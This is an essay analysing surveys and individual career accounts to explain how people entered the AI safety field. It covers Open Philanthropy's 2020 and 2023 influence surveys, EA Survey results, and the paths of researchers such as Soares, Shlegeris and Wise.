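Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering "longtermist priority work", a loose term for the work its staff thought most important for the long-term future. Many respondents worked on AI risk or planned to. Others worked on preventing pandemics or building the effective altruism movement, and a substantial share had not decided.

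Advisers in these fields recommended people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, and nobody could volunteer. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would rather keep that person in the field than see a one-off $150,000 donation go to their second-favourite organisation. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied, a very high rate for a form that probably took three hours, though there was a $200 reward. The group was academically successful. Open Philanthropy reported that 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

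The advisers were also looking for people whose prospects they had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017, which would have ruled out most of the earliest entrants. By then Soares had been running MIRI for two years, and Tallinn had been giving money away for most of a decade. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the effects respondents described had happened between 2015 and 2018. The survey is therefore better evidence of how well Yudkowsky's old essays were still recruiting people than of their effect when they were new.

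### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy began with an open question, asking respondents to think of anything since they became teenagers that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Respondents then chose the four most important things. They could name any kind of influence, such as a parent or a blog, and gave 867 answers in all. Staff calculated each influence's share of those answers and the percentage of respondents who mentioned it anywhere in their open answers.

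Respondents only then reached a list of 34 organisations, written works, and places to meet or talk, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the matching degrees of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers only three times, which stopped enthusiasts from giving everything a 10. If someone ticked two answers for the same influence, staff took the average. The third measure was the total of these "impact points". The fourth was based on respondents' picks of the three influences that had helped them most.

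Staff calculated most of these measures twice, once treating everyone equally and once giving each respondent a weight. The weight was a guess at how much good the person's career would do, so one respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as five with a weight of 20. If w is a respondent's weight and s is the number of points that person gave an influence, the influence's weighted share is

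sum of (w × s) for that influence ÷ sum of (w × s) for all influences.

Suppose there were only two respondents, Ana and Ben, and two influences, a series of essays and a workshop. Ana has a weight of 20 and says the essays helped her a lot and the workshop helped slightly. Ben has a weight of 100 and says the workshop helped. For the essays, he ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped", which averages to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

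| | Weight | Essays | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Unweighted total | | 11 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 300 | 320 |

The essays get 73% of the unweighted points but only 48% of the weighted ones. Ben was lukewarm about both, but his answers count for five times as much as Ana's.

OpenAI did far better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Otherwise, the weights usually made only a moderate difference. They were rough guesses, and Open Philanthropy said it would already have changed some of them. It also reran the analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, and the main results hardly changed.

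The wording of the question mattered more. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name it unprompted. It advised readers to ignore its own ranking because it had run the survey and could see who gave each answer. Local effective altruism groups did better on the open questions, where they ranked first or joint first, than on the list, where they ranked fourth or seventh. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't say which measure was best and recommended giving all four about equal weight.

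### What respondents credited

Seven influences did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's conferences), local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did as well on some measures and worse on others.

Yudkowsky's works were in the top group even though he had stopped publishing them by the time most respondents became interested. He finished the Sequences in 2009 and the novel in March 2015, and the median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015.

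The early rationalist channels may also have done better together than any of them did alone. Staff asked respondents to keep Yudkowsky's writing separate from LessWrong, and split LessWrong into two items, one for before its 2017 change of management and one for after. When someone credited a workshop that MIRI and CFAR ran jointly, each organisation got half. These rules are sensible for deciding where to send the next grant, but someone who found the Sequences on LessWrong and later went to a joint workshop would have spread the credit over four rows, even though a historian would probably call that one route. Rose classified 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, so outsiders can't add up the scores for all the rationalist items.

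CFAR's place in the second group is less certain than its rank suggests. With all respondents weighted equally, it came fourth among answers to the open question about the four most important things, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. If three or four of them had given a different answer, its rank could have been quite different.

No item in the survey got more than 10% of the total points, so the early channels were among many influences of similar size. The highest-scoring item got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, whereas staff had thought it plausible before the survey that a few efforts were more than 100 times as influential as others.

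Organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit given to the listed influences, written works 20 to 30%, and groups and forums 10 to 20%. In the open question, where respondents could also name people they had talked to, the split was roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for particular people, 15% for written works and 10% for groups and forums.

These shares are not adjusted for size or cost. An organisation may need dozens of staff to earn its points, while Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer each scored higher than some organisations through their writing alone. A few people rivalled organisations just by giving advice and making introductions, though only answers to the open-ended question could show this.

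University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit given to effective altruism groups, with Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounting for 40 to 55%. These figures are weak evidence about LessWrong meetups like the one Krakovna attended in Boston, since the question was about a different set of groups.

### How they first heard

Rose also read each respondent's account of how they first encountered these ideas. Open Philanthropy reported that a friend, relative or other individual had played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), and that personal contact was the central feature in about 26%. The difference comes from cases such as a reader who tries HPMOR because a friend mentions it, loves it and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Rose credited the novel rather than the friend in such cases, reasoning that any friend could have suggested it but nothing else could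 have taken its place.

Recruitment by word of mouth was common, but no individual had introduced more than two of the respondents.

Comparing these figures with the credit for later influence suggests that different channels mattered at different stages. Nearly two-thirds of first contacts involved no personal relationship. But when the same people named the four things that had mattered most, organisations and particular people got about 70% of the credit given to identifiable influences. Many seem to have discovered the ideas on their own but needed other people in order to act on them. Another possible explanation is that people remember a job offer better than a blog post.

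### The 2023 survey

Three years later, Coefficient Giving's staff repeated the exercise with 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and some people early in their careers. They again asked for the four most important influences on each person's career, without offering a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the most common answers, including these:

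| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong alone | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
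| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky was by far the most frequently named author, with more than twice as many mentions as MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. University groups and 80,000 Hours were named much more often than Yudkowsky. ESPR was named surprisingly often for a summer camp that started in 2016 and took teenagers, many of whom would still have been students in 2023.

CFAR does not appear among the published answers, although the list includes items that only five people named. Staff sorted the answers by hand and may have put some mentions of CFAR under another heading. The period probably matters too, because the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic made residential workshops hard to run for much of the time. CFAR's own count of changed careers dates from 2017, so both results can be right.

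Adding up the rationalist rows would not give the total share of people those channels influenced, because each person could name four things and so be counted more than once. The percentages in a complete table could add up to 400%. Someone like Nanda, who credited HPMOR, ESPR, his university group and 80,000 Hours, could have appeared in four rows.

We can still put limits on the total. The rows for Yudkowsky, LessWrong, Alexander and ESPR contain 65 mentions. If nobody named more than one of them, those mentions came from 65 people, or 20% of respondents. If everyone who named one of the other three also named Yudkowsky, they came from 37 people, or 11%. The actual number is probably between these limits, since people who like one of these things often like the others. These are percentages of people, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of credit from 2020.

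Coefficient Giving, the survey's sponsor, had a stake in the answers because 60% of respondents had something in their top four that it was funding. Someone answering a major funder's survey could easily think first of things it funds. Some respondents also came to the survey through organisations that work to bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged these problems and tried to allow for them in their own use of the results. The size of the bias is hard to judge from outside, but it would tend to favour current programmes over a blogger's essays from 2008.

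### The wider movement

The annual Effective Altruism Survey is much larger, and anyone in the movement can take it. In Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein's *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. Of these, 16.3% had heard of it through a personal contact, 12.8% through 80,000 Hours, and 9% through books, articles and blog posts. LessWrong was one of several sources whose shares had fallen by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points since 2019.

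Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents were somewhat more likely to have come through LessWrong or HPMOR than people in this larger survey. One explanation is that LessWrong's readers were already more interested in AI and the long-term future. In the *EA Survey 2020* report on causes, Moss and Schmiess found that respondents gave global poverty the highest average rating of any cause, ahead of AI risk. Many of them had no reason to work on AI safety, so their routes into the movement are a poor guide to how AI safety researchers entered the field.

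The larger survey also has a version of the sponsor problem. A quarter of respondents had reached it through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Moss and colleagues excluded these respondents, the proportion who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%. This overcorrects, because people who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are more likely to follow its links. Still, the drop shows how much a result can depend on where the organisers advertise the survey.

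In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss found that LessWrong had continued to decline, both from one survey to the next and among more recent joiners. Personal contact had risen to 22.6%. HPMOR was still the most commonly named book after those by Singer and MacAskill.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. The survey had just over 2,000 respondents in 2020 and over 3,500 in 2022, so if LessWrong's share had dropped from 5% to 4%, the number of respondents it represented would still have risen from about 100 to 140. The differences between older and newer members also don't prove that the site became less persuasive, because people who arrived through different channels may have left at different rates.

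The 2022 survey also found that 18.4% of men had first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact, compared with 30.2% of everyone else. Men were slightly more likely to have come through LessWrong. Recruiting through blogs would therefore probably have brought in fewer women than recruiting through friends.

Of these surveys, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* came closest to examining why people stay. Respondents reported what had made them more or less likely to remain engaged with effective altruism over the previous 12 months, and personal contacts were the only factor that had made a difference either way for a majority. But people who had left the movement were unlikely to take the survey, and staying engaged with effective altruism is not the same as keeping a job in AI safety.

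### Who was still there later?

None of these surveys measures lasting contribution, if that means five years of work in the field. Some of the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 were only planning to enter the field, and the weights were forecasts of respondents' careers. A respondent who named the Sequences and then left the field for a job at a bank in 2021 would still count in the Sequences' favour.

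Coefficient Giving could fairly easily study which channels produced lasting contributors. It knows who the 217 people were, and about six years have passed, so its staff could look up where each person works now and compare those who named Yudkowsky, CFAR or LessWrong with the rest. Most of the information is probably on public websites. Some groups would include only a few people, but the result would still be better evidence than anything published so far.

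Without such a study, the best evidence about who stayed comes from individual careers. Nine entrants have a documented link to an early channel and a known place in the field today:

| | First documented contact | Decisive second step | Started | Role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Overcoming Bias, 2007–08 | Meeting Yudkowsky | About 2009 | Donor, co-founder of FLI and CSER |
| Soares | Overcoming Bias, 2008 | Reading the Sequences, then a MIRI workshop | 2014 | President of MIRI |
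| Muehlhauser | LessWrong, about 2010 | A call from Helm, then a fellowship | 2011 | Leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving |
| Christiano | On LessWrong by 2010 | Research associate at the institute | By 2012 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Krakovna | Rationality minicamp, 2011 | Boston meetups and a shared house | 2014 | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind |
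| Grace | Unknown | Visiting fellowship | By 2015 | AI Impacts |
| Nanda | HPMOR, about 2012–13 | Advice from 80,000 Hours, then internships | 2020 | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind |
| Kidd | HPMOR and LessWrong, in high school | *The Precipice* | By 2022 | Co-leads MATS |
| Turner | HPMOR, probably 2016–17 | *Superintelligence* | 2018 | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind |

Which step was decisive is a matter of judgement. Krakovna never said what persuaded her, and Kidd ranked his university group above the book. MIRI's recruits from 2013 to 2015, such as Garrabrant and Taylor, are missing because CFAR's case studies focus on what its workshops did for them and contain much less about how they first came across the community.

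At least five of the nine started by reading Yudkowsky, three with his novel and two with his essays on Overcoming Bias. Muehlhauser started on the site Yudkowsky founded. Nobody in the table is known to have started with a local meetup or one of the institute's fellowships.

The second step usually involved other people. For seven of the nine, it was a meeting, a call, a place on a programme, a role at the institute or, in Krakovna's case, housemates. For the other two, Turner and Kidd, it was a book by an Oxford philosopher. The 2020 respondents described roughly the same pattern, although they were a different and mostly later group.

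Eight of the nine pass the five-year test, and Kidd is close to the threshold. This high rate mostly reflects how people become visible rather than how well the early channels worked. Someone who left the field after two years is much less likely to have given interviews about how they got into it. The nine also have a connection to the rationalist community by definition. A table of nine people chosen from university machine learning departments would look very different, and HPMOR might not appear in it.

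### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of researchers would not tell us how good each channel was at producing them. For that we would also need to know how many people had passed through the channel and done something else. The rate is

people who entered the field through the channel ÷ everyone who went through the channel.

For nearly all of the early channels, both the number of people reached and the number who became researchers are uncertain. Alexander's figure for HPMOR's readership is very rough, and nobody knows how many of those readers became researchers. LessWrong's surveys counted only the people who filled them in. The volunteers who ran meetups had no reason to keep a central register. CFAR is the main exception because it knew its alumni by name, though many never answered its survey.

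The ranking of channels can reverse depending on whether they are compared by the number of researchers they produced or by the share of their audience who became researchers. Suppose the novel had 300,000 readers, 60 of whom became AI safety researchers, while a series of workshops had 900 participants, 15 of whom did. The novel would have produced four times as many researchers, but a workshop participant would have been more than 80 times as likely as a reader to become one (1 in 60 against 1 in 5,000).

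A donor would also have to consider cost. Another thousand people can read a free novel at almost no extra cost, but a residential workshop needs staff, beds and meals for everyone who comes.

One channel can also depend on another. If the workshops in this example had recruited only from the novel's readers, closing the novel's website would eventually have left the workshops without participants.

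Counting researchers also leaves out people who helped in other ways, such as a donor who paid a researcher's salary for ten years. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through HPMOR.

### Three meanings of "most"

Yudkowsky's writing appears to have been the most common starting point for contributors who entered the field before about 2015. Most of the nine read it first, and LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had most often found the site through the novel. His writing remained important among later entrants but had much more competition. By 2020, people most often discovered effective altruism through personal contacts and 80,000 Hours.

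A programme organiser might care more about the odds that a given participant will become a contributor. Those odds are almost certainly highest in small, selective programmes. No blog or novel could come near the rate at which MIRI's first summer fellows went on to work for the institute. But the fellows were already interested in the problem when they arrived, so much of the credit belongs to whoever interested them in it.

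The two blogs are the strongest candidates for having brought in the field's most influential people, though the numbers are too small for statistics. They were the first documented contact for Tallinn, Soares, Muehlhauser and Christiano. Counting entrants doesn't capture differences in influence, since each of these four counts as one, the same as someone who spent five years as a junior researcher.

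Timing may explain the influence of these four as much as the channels they came through. The field was tiny when they began, and it would be very hard now to rise from intern to director as quickly as Muehlhauser did.

The 2020 weights were meant to address this problem among more recent entrants. If some channels had been especially good at attracting future leaders, they should have done much better once the most promising respondents counted for more, but mostly they didn't. Whatever had helped many respondents had usually helped a large share of the most promising ones too. But the weights were guesses about people whose careers had mostly just begun. A similar panel in 2011 might have given little weight to a former evangelical blogger who thought he wasn't special enough to be an unpaid fellow.

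## What do entrants say moved them?

When someone names the Sequences in a survey, we learn what influenced her but not why she entered the field. The essays may have convinced her that AI was dangerous, or they may mainly have shown her a group of people she wanted to join. To find out which, we have to look at the reasons people give for their decision.

*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people in different jobs and subfields, conducted by an interviewer working with the organisation Nonlinear. The interviewer warned that they were not a random sample, and that people who had tried the field and given up would be missing. One of the eleven, Vael Gates, did not want to be considered an AI safety researcher. The group was also unusually academic. Nearly all had started a doctorate, though three had dropped out. A commenter looked up the research staff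 of a few AI safety organisations and found that only 5 of 11 at MIRI had started one, and 1 of 8 at Redwood Research, a newer group.

All eleven people profiled had studied a scientific or technical subject. All at least knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. Three said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours. Four of the profiles mention early rationalist writing, and four people had taken part in a MIRI fellowship or workshop. However, the article is mostly career advice and gives each person's history only a paragraph.

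### The reasons people give

Some entrants had wanted to do a great deal of good long before they thought about AI. In high school, Dan Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, which argues that morality demands far more of people than they usually suppose. The book made him want to work exceptionally hard. In his first year at college an acquaintance, Bastian Stern, suggested AI, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in trading. Scott Emmons took an ethics course in his first year, read Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* and became interested in utilitarianism. *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours then turned his general wish to do academic research into an interest in AI safety. Soares, similarly, had meant to save the world since he was fourteen.

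Other people credit an argument. Ondrej Bajgar was studying mathematics when he read a popular article about AI on the blog Wait But Why, which convinced him that AI would be enormously important. But he responded by learning machine learning, not safety, and took a job at IBM Watson. His work took him to the large AI conferences, where, over some years, he came to worry that the field was moving fast and paying little attention to the long-term effects.

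John Wentworth entered AI safety because he liked the problem. He had known about the field in college without giving it much attention. During five years as a data scientist he became absorbed in the nature of agency, roughly what it takes for something to pursue goals, and at first this had nothing to do with AI. He left his start-up in 2018, the year MIRI's researchers published a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The essays looked much like his own private research, and part of the field's appeal was that other people there cared about his question. He went to MIRI's summer fellowship that year and then got a grant to work on AI safety.

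Learning that suitable jobs exist also helps. Ethan Perez had competed in mathematics at school, studied computer science and was looking for a way to do some good with it when he found 80,000 Hours recommending machine learning research. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate. He moved further towards safety after reading a proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Gates, by contrast, wanted to combine social science with AI safety after a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley, found few positions that did so, and decided to "make up a job".

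Most of these people had more than one kind of reason. Perez wanted to be useful, liked the work, learned of a career and was influenced by a paper, and calling any one of these the real reason would be arbitrary. Two longer accounts show how such reasons fit together, and in both, other people play a larger part than they do in the eleven profiles.

### Buck Shlegeris

Buck Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, where he has worked since mid-2021. According to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, he has a computer science degree from the Australian National University and worked at MIRI before joining Redwood. He was reading LessWrong by about 2010, when he was, in his words, a child.

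He told Greenberg (2022), in *Taking pleasure in being wrong*, that most people at the time seemed to think it was crazy to worry about powerful AI destroying humanity. Their arguments seemed weak to him, as if they had come up with them quickly and didn't care much about the answer. He still thinks he was right to distrust them. But he then assumed his own picture of how AI would develop was accurate, and most of its details turned out to be wrong. He said it is easier to notice that a common opinion is mistaken than to work out what is true.

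Despite believing this, he became the first engineer at a start-up called Triplebyte rather than going into AI safety research. He planned to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The plan looked worse to him as his respect for Open Philanthropy grew, presumably because a good funder with plenty of money leaves less for a small donor to do. By 2017 he thought it mostly obvious that he should stop. He stayed a few months longer because two prominent effective altruists advised him to, and he later thought their advice was mistaken.

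That May, MIRI advertised an internship for software engineers. Shlegeris applied and got an offer, but he would have had to quit Triplebyte, which was doing well, and he expected any later engineering job to pay much less. He quit anyway a few months later, studied machine learning and, as a volunteer, helped MIRI interview technical candidates.

He also tried to judge whether MIRI's research was any good by reading a lot of what people had written about it online, but thought afterwards that he had done "a pretty bad job of thinking about all this". He then received two offers at once, a permanent job at MIRI and a month's trial with Christiano at OpenAI. He took the trial, mostly to learn how Christiano and his colleagues thought. He wasn't great at the work, partly because he didn't enjoy machine learning experiments, and OpenAI told him to learn more and apply again if he wanted to.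 He accepted the job at MIRI.

While Shlegeris still worked at MIRI, someone asked him publicly why he had joined. He answered that he had joined without a strong model of his own of why MIRI's work made sense. Soares's thoughts on computer science and physics had deeply impressed him, and Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing. Shlegeris also thought he could be more useful at MIRI than elsewhere, because he knew the style of programming it used and could help with recruiting.

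He regarded quitting Triplebyte and joining MIRI as separate decisions with different causes. Argument had persuaded him years before that AI might be dangerous, and there were enough useful things he could do about it that he would have left his job in any case. He chose MIRI over other employers out of admiration and a sense of where his skills were wanted. This is a reasonable way to choose when you can't assess the research yourself, but it isn't very reliable, because someone who is brilliant about physics can still be wrong about how to make AI safe.

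### Julia Wise

Julia Wise, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 but did not want to put money into work on AI risk. Years later she wrote about why, separating the reasons she gave herself at the time from what she now thinks were the underlying ones.

She could see how an AI with the wrong goals might end everything. But she had told herself that, with so much suffering in the world, perhaps this would not be so bad, and she didn't know what anyone would do about it anyway.

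She thinks that underneath, she was already dedicated to global health and didn't want another cause competing for the same donations. Giving money to MIRI seemed to be the one concrete thing a reader could do about AI, and she didn't understand what MIRI was doing or how it would help. The people who worried about AI also all seemed to be "California tech guys", which was not her culture.

In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's, who had once worked at an early version of MIRI, talked to old friends there and became very worried that powerful AI might arrive soon. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Wise saw her as one of her own people. Seeing how concerned her friend was, Wise began to take the danger seriously and to feel it "viscerally".

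When she looked at the field again, there were new projects on AI policy, which she found easier to understand than MIRI's research. By then she also had children, and felt strongly that they should have long and healthy lives. She had noticed, too, that she worried more about lives not being worth living when she was depressed, though she didn't claim to know which mood gave the more accurate view.

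The argument itself seems to have played little part in moving Wise in 2017. She had already accepted its central point in 2011, when she saw that AI might be the end of everything. Her friend told her it might happen sooner, but by Wise's account, who told her mattered most. She concludes that a subculture's style is weak evidence of whether its members are right, and thinks her annoyance at "AI people" should have warned her that group identity was influencing her thinking.

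Wise did not become an AI safety researcher. Her work already supported effective altruism in general, and she didn't think she would be more useful in a specialised job. She became more willing to donate to AI safety but found that others had already funded most of the obvious projects, so she kept giving to global health and to building the movement. She also started encouraging people to consider working on global catastrophes.

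One reader who recognised much of this had read the Sequences in about 2012 and quickly agreed that a badly designed superintelligence could be a disaster, but resented what the subject was doing to a movement that might otherwise have saved more children from malaria. The essays conveyed urgency but offered no definite course of action, so the only ways to show you took them seriously seemed to be things like moving to Berkeley or paying to be frozen after death. The reader was willing to believe, but not to become a "capital-B Believer". Many people who found the early blogs may have stopped at the same point. Ordinary jobs let them work on the danger without joining a tribe.

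### What outside researchers heard

Academics who study the AI safety community have mostly examined how it works rather than why people joined it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, held together by the ways its members recruit each other and produce knowledge.

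They begin with an imagined student whose path, they write, approximates a very real one. She studies computer science, worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build and wants like-minded company. So she joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing risks from AI. She finds the community before the argument, whereas many of the entrants in earlier sections read alone for months or years before they met anyone. Dates probably explain part of the difference. A student in 2022 could join a campus group, while Soares in 2008 and Kidd in high school had a website instead.

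Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, spoke more directly about motives in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of Overthink, a podcast by two philosophers. She criticizes the field and thinks much of its work is too abstract to show that it has made anything safer, but she found most of her interviewees very earnest. Many seemed to want a community where they could talk about these dangers and be taken seriously, without stigma. In 2019 she also knew people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

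She was harsher about the rewards. In her view, someone could tell himself he was working on these problems while earning perhaps $400,000 at Anthropic, and people in the field, paid or unpaid, had a story in which they would be the reason humanity reached utopia. She also noticed a good deal of concern about how history would remember them.

Some of Ahmed's account agrees with what entrants say. Wanting somewhere to discuss a strange worry is a social motive, but a person has to have the worry first, so both argument and company could have moved her interviewees. The hero story is a less friendly name for the ambition Soares described in himself and the heroic responsibility Kidd took from HPMOR. She also mentions money and reputation, which few entrants list among their reasons. But she gave these as impressions in a conversation, without saying how many people they applied to. In a second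 project, announced by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, she and her colleagues studied the working practices of alignment researchers. Like the first, it examined what people did rather than why they entered the field.

In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, Meindertsma, who founded a campaign to pause AI, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats AI safety workers, discuss why people enter the field or dismiss its concerns. Both expect AI to go badly, and they warn that this affects which coping mechanisms they are likely to notice.

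### Memory, and the question asked

Accounts given years later can get even simple facts wrong. According to his profile, Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, was reading LessWrong as it was getting started in 2008, but the site opened in 2009. Kumar may have been thinking of Overcoming Bias, or the interviewer may have made the mistake. The error hardly matters to his story, but people's reasons for entering the field can also be misremembered or misreported, and nobody can check those against a website's records.

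Shlegeris has explained his motivation at least three times, with a different emphasis each time. He talked about the people when someone asked why he had joined MIRI, and about the argument when Greenberg asked him about being right when most people are wrong. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a 2025 conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he said that he tells possible recruits that Redwood's work makes an AI takeover less likely, and feels a little strange about it because his own motivation is "in some sense a pretty weird other thing".

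The two had been discussing whether we might live in a simulation, and whether civilisations that never meet could still, in effect, bargain with each other. Greenblatt thought the difference between pitch and motive was small. He suggested that a chair company doesn't mislead new staff by failing to mention that chairs are mostly empty space. He also said that he had not thought about such ideas in any detail when he first decided to work on AI safety. People can therefore stay in the field for quite different reasons from those that brought them in, and when asked why they entered, they may well give their reasons for staying.

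Shlegeris's three answers don't contradict each other, but he gave all of them at least seven years after he started reading LessWrong, and there is no diary from 2010 to compare them with.

Krakovna comes closest to having left both an account from the time and a later one. Her essay from late 2013 is about finding good company and hardly mentions AI. In her later interview, she told the story more briefly, going almost straight to her conviction that AI safety mattered and leaving out the shared house. Both accounts are probably true. She may not yet have committed to AI safety in 2013, and an interviewer who wants to know about her career has little reason to ask about her housemates.

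Turner also left both an early and a later account. In his early posts he credited *Superintelligence*. About four years later, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he listed his mistakes, which were largely social. He had let social dynamics distract him, tried to catch up with other thinkers, deferred too much and seen the world through "a status lens". One reader objected that trying to catch up with the best people in a field is a good way to learn it. None of this shows that status drew Turner in. He wasn't going to impress the professors who had dismissed the subject, but he could have wanted the respect of the people he was reading, and he would not necessarily have said so in his early posts.

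### Why friendship, status and money may go missing

Rationalists hold that people should believe things because of evidence and argument. Among them, "I joined because I liked the people" can sound like an admission that the speaker has no better reason for the belief, even if it is accurate. Someone who came for the people and also found the argument convincing will naturally mention the argument.

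People in the field discourage deference even when they interview each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked experts about the dangers they expected and the field's mistakes, and told them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. This is a sensible way to collect independent opinions, but the same rule would have excluded Shlegeris's true reason for choosing MIRI, which was deference to others.

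Reputation may add to the pressure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarizing Ahmed's research, notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. If colleagues and funders think well of people who follow arguments wherever they lead, a story about having done so benefits the person telling it. That person need not be lying, and may have told the story so often that they no longer remember what else moved them.

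Friendship's influence is also hard to describe. People can name an essay and remember finishing it, but they can't say which of many dinners made a worry feel normal. When Open Philanthropy asked people in 2020 what had influenced them, without asking for their reasons, many credited particular individuals. People are evidently willing to mention their friends when the question invites it.

How embarrassing an influence is to admit depends on who is listening. The MIT students whom Alexander described admitted to the fan fiction only in private, but it would be easier to admit to among rationalists.

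Entrants mostly mention money as something they gave up. Hendrycks chose not to go into trading. Shlegeris hesitated to leave Triplebyte because he expected to earn less. He also remembered a very young trader at Redwood's December 2021 machine learning boot camp who said frankly that he was unlikely to switch because his salary was too high. The trader now works on safety at an AI company, and Shlegeris remarked that the trader would have made more by taking such a job straight away.

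Pay is unlikely to have motivated the earliest entrants, since the visiting fellows had no stipend and Soares's first role at MIRI was unpaid. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into preparing people to work on the dangers of AI, and that one of its fellowships could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year plus expenses. A student who accepts that money may be entirely sincere, but pay is more relevant to explaining why people entered the field in 2023 than in 2009.

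Status is harder to assess as a motive, because it can also push people away. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of an interview from 2026, describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label and argues that this leads people to work on making AI more capable instead of safer. But people can also gain status within a small circle, as Muehlhauser's quick promotion showed.

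Some people may instead exaggerate their worse motives, because rationalists also admire those who confess to bias. Wise, Turner and Shlegeris all volunteered unflattering things about themselves. In *People working on x-risks*, a forum discussion of what motivates people, one person put their motivation at 5% concern for the consequences, 45% curiosity and 50% status, then added, "I'm sort of joking." The same person also said that the research was important, and that when they felt unmotivated, it helped to remember that very important people thought so too.

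Confidential interviews might draw franker answers, particularly from people who have left the field and no longer need its good opinion. In *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers*, a doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College invited current and former researchers to talk confidentially for 45 to 60 minutes about how they found meaning and motivation in the work. The student promised to post the findings on the forum where the invitation appeared, but does not appear to have published them yet.

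## Would they have come anyway?

People may know why they entered AI safety but not whether they would have entered without the blog or workshop they credit. Jessica Taylor thought she would probably have joined MIRI anyway, only later. Soares had never considered the problem before he read the Sequences, and he had another plan for his life.

### Few other places to hear the argument

Soares's university courses in AI had not led him to the argument that it might be dangerous, and Krakovna had hardly thought about the subject before her first minicamp. Muehlhauser credited one paragraph with changing his mind, and Tallinn credited one meeting.

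The worry was old. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. A 2003 paper by Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and that destroys humanity for the raw material. A determined reader could have found all this in a library, but Muehlhauser read I. J. Good's 1965 paragraph 45 years later, on LessWrong.

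If the blogs had never existed, a university department would have been a poor substitute. David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that he was already worried AI could cause human extinction when he went to study under the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He hoped the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

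### The same kinds of people

On the other hand, the entrants were rather alike. Many had a talent for mathematics or programming, and several had wanted to do an enormous amount of good before they heard about AI risk. Many people like this would have ended up working near AI in the 2010s anyway, and some of them would surely have started to worry about its risks.

Several people, including Soares, Kidd and Turner, also needed more than one encounter with the idea. For those who kept running into it, missing one encounter might have delayed them by only a year or two.

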